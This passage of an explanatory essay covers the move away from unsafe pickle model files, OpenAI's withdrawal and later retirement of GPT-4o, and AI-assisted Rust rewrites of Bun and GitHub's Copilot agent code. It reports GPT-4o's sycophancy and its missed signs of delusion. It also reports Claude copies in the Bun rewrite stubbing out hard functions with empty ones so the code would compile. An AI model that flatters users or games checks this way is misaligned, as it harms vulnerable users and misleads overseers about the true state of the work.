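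In a sample of older repositories that were still active, 98.7% of those that added safetensors kept their original PyTorch files. PyTorch is the most popular toolkit for building models, and it usually saves them using pickle. Owners have reason to keep both files, because older programs may load the original by name. Rented language models present a similar problem. Kim found their names written into the program itself in 94% of migrations.

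Most of these old files are harmless, but software has to keep accepting pickle to open them, and software that accepts a harmless pickle file may also accept a malicious one.

In late 2022, PyTorch introduced a restricted loader that lets a pickle file use only a short list of approved functions, and made it the default about two years later. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that the loader would block. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times a month.

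Some library developers have responded by turning the restricted loader off. The team behind flair, a text-analysis library, did this because flair's models use functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Anyone who loads a model through flair then loses the protection, even if the file is malicious.

### A safer way to open old files

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which replaces PyTorch's single list of approved functions with a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to work out which functions a benign model would need. When someone loads a model, PickleBall blocks calls to any other function. If the model file mentions an unexpected function but never calls it, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and lets the model load.

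In tests, PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted loader. The extra checks added less than 2% to the typical loading time.

Of the 51 harmless models that failed, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Kellas and colleagues trace those failures to inconsistent names, such as a file that uses a shortened name for a function that PickleBall lists under its full name. Fixing all 44 would raise the success rate to 97%. But today most models from those YOLO versions don't load, and their users would be tempted to turn the protection off.

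The perfect record against malicious models also doesn't prove that PickleBall will catch every attack. By the zero-failure rule, 84 successes without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3.5%, provided future attacks resemble past ones. An attacker who knew about PickleBall might combine several permitted functions to do something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but don't rule it out.

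Many users instead rely on scanners that warn about suspicious contents in a file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Users who see warnings on a quarter of harmless files may learn to ignore them. Qin and colleagues' own scanner checks what a file would do with each function rather than relying on the function's name. In their tests, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless models and caught all 92 malicious ones.

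PickleBall and better scanners are interim measures, and they are most useful for models whose owners will never convert them.

### When users want the old model back

OpenAI took only five days to release and withdraw its excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The release began on Thursday the 24th and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

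OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial over them. It had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily.

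The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model more agreeable. Users' approval was also part of the test that should have caught the problem. People tend to like flattery, so a trial based on their preferences was more likely to hide this hazard than reveal it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release.

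This withdrawal was quick because the previous version was ready and users had spent only a few days with the new one. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also withdrew a June 2025 update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, when automated monitoring detected more flagged content.

Removing GPT-4o itself took much longer, because by August 2025 it had been ChatGPT's usual model for over a year.

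| Date | Days after first removal | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 0 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and starts removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, without notice |
| 8 August | 1 | Chief executive Sam Altman promises to bring it back for Plus subscribers |
| 12 August | 5 | GPT-4o is available to all paying users again |
| 29 January 2026 | 175 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February | 190 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT for most users |
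| 3 April | 239 | It leaves the custom chatbots of business and education customers |
| 14 January 2027 | 525 | Planned shutdown in the API |

GPT-5 was stronger at reasoning and programming, but some people used GPT-4o for other things. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance". GPT-5 did not fully replace it for that user. OpenAI later said that such feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it made warmer and easier to customise. OpenAI therefore spent some of the 190 days making the replacement cover uses it had overlooked.

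The same warmth was also part of the risk. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison also describes a TikTok in which Casey Fiesler, a professor, argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but that people who already depend on it could be hurt by losing it without warning. Removing a model abruptly may therefore be hardest on the users who most need a safer one.

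OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o for the final time because the newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give danger as a reason. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so its share among those users was higher.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, and users got 15 days. Three days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that people were looking for ways to keep the model. GPT-4o was still available through the API, and Willison had predicted in August that some users would move to other chat services built on it. OpenAI has since given longer warnings for some models in ChatGPT. In May 2026, it announced 30 days' notice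 for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3.

### Making new work safe first

Most new models on Hugging Face no longer use pickle. By April 2026 safetensors was the site's default format, so developers could adopt it without making a security decision. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 9.3% of them.

The overall share did not necessarily fall from 44.9% to 9.3%, because the earlier count included repositories of every age. But the gap suggests that much of the remaining pickle use is in older repositories. Some new pickle files are by-products. Kellas and colleagues found people who had adapted a safetensors model and then added a small pickle file containing their training settings. Others belong to widely used models, such as an OpenAI model in the recent sample with 7.2 million downloads a month.

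Speed also gave people who didn't care about security a reason to use safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that it can load models about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. In one of the conversion discussions, a developer said that speed was the main reason to use it.

Google's Android operating system is the best evidence that changing only the new work can reduce harm. Many of Android's worst security flaws were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as memory it has already released for another use. The older languages C and C++ rely on programmers to avoid these errors, while Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically.

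Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages but left most of the old code in place. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Vander Stoep and Rebert of Google reported that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these errors also fell, from 223 a year to fewer than 50, so their share didn't shrink just because other flaws became more common. In November 2025 Google reported that the share had dropped below 20%.

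This worked because flaws are concentrated in recent code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so it becomes safer if nobody changes it much. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. If the decline is exponential, then

remaining flaws = initial flaws × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the number of years and *h*, the time in which half the flaws disappear, is between about 1.7 and 2.8 years. Had Android stopped adding unsafe code completely in 2019, this formula would predict a 3.4- to 7.4-fold fall by 2024. The actual fall was at least 4.5-fold, even though programmers were still adding some unsafe code. Better testing and other protections probably helped as well.

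Rust also made the work easier. Google reported in 2025 that its programmers undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust code spent 25% less time in review. Some of the difference may come from which teams and tasks used Rust, but it gave programmers a reason to switch besides security.

The Android approach works less well for pickle. Old C++ code gets safer as developers fix its flaws, but a program that accepts pickle files from strangers doesn't get safer with age, because an attacker can make a new malicious file at any time.

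### Rewriting old code with AI

Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript software, had many memory errors of the kind that Google was trying to avoid. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year without AI. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the dated record of 6,502 code changes supports the 11-day figure.

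Sumner first spent about three hours writing translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. Many copies of Claude then worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The first complete version didn't run. Sorting out the dependencies between its parts exposed about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 copies of Claude worked through together.

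Copies of Claude interfered with one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned the commands that caused this. When he told them to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Reviewers also caught serious errors in code that compiled, including one that released the same memory twice, the kind of flaw the rewrite was meant to prevent.

Bun's existing tests made the project practical. They contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun uses. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026, the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor. This is strong evidence that the new version preserves the behaviour the tests check, but users may depend on behaviour that no test covers.

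The new version reached people in stages. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found it running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently on millions of devices. But 66 days after the tests passed, Bun's developers had made it available only in an early test channel, not in a regular release. A company can learn a lot by running new software in its own product first, but mostly about how that product uses the software.

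The rewrite also left some of the hazard in place. About a fifth of Bun's code is in C++, and the project includes several C and C++ libraries. Sumner asked for a close translation of the old code, so the Rust version contains sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't enforce all its memory rules. He plans to reduce these gradually after the release.

GitHub did a larger rewrite, of the software that runs its Copilot agent, an AI programming assistant. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and put the AI cost at an estimated $120,000. The engineer thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two, so the rewrite was roughly three to seven times as fast as that estimate. The figure for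 Bun was about 33 times, but it counts only the 11 days Sumner took to get the tests passing, not the later work of releasing the software.

Speed has an additional benefit in a rewrite, because the old program keeps changing in the meantime. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical project that is supposed to take nine months. At the end of that time it still needs six more, because colleagues have added features to the old version. If every month of rewriting creates *g* months of extra work, then

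total time = planned time / (1 − *g*)

In the example, *g* is 6/9, so the nine-month project takes 27 months unless someone stops the new features. If AI makes the rewriting 33 times faster and colleagues keep adding features at the old pace, *g* falls to about 0.02 and the extra work adds little time. If AI speeds up the new features just as much, *g* stays the same.

### The stages that AI has not shortened

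How much faster a replacement becomes overall depends on how much of the work AI can do. If programming takes up a share *w* of the project and AI makes it *k* times faster, then

new total time = old total time × (1 − *w* + *w*/*k*)

If programming became 33 times as fast (*k* = 33), a project that is 80% programming would finish about 4.5 times as fast, but one that is only 10% programming would save less than a tenth of its time. Replacing a retired language model usually involves little programming, which helps explain why most developers in Kim's data were late even though many used AI assistants.

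AI can also speed up some kinds of testing. For a close translation like Bun's, a programmer can have AI generate thousands of inputs, run them through both programs and check that the results match. These tests can't detect a hazard that both versions share, because the old program's output is used as the correct answer. Somebody still has to decide what the right answer is, as Tursio's team did when it checked its test questions by hand.

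Neither rewrite shows that AI can speed up approval by an outside authority. Sumner could decide within days to adopt the new version of Bun because no regulator had to agree. A medical device company could rewrite its software just as quickly and then wait months for permission to sell it, unless the change fell under a plan the regulator had already approved. AI might help the company prepare its application or help the regulator read it, but faster programming alone would only get the project to the approval stage sooner.

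The safetensors conversions show the same limit on adoption. Software did all the conversion work, but most owners still didn't accept the result. A better AI could check each converted model and answer owners' technical doubts, which might persuade some who hesitated, but it would not help with owners who never read the request.

Changing the default can reach developers who would not switch on their own. In April 2026 Hugging Face said it was working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself could save models in safetensors. If PyTorch makes safetensors its default format, developers who have never heard of the problem with pickle files will stop producing them when they update their software. Programs would still need a safe way to open old pickle files, or a date after which they stop opening them.
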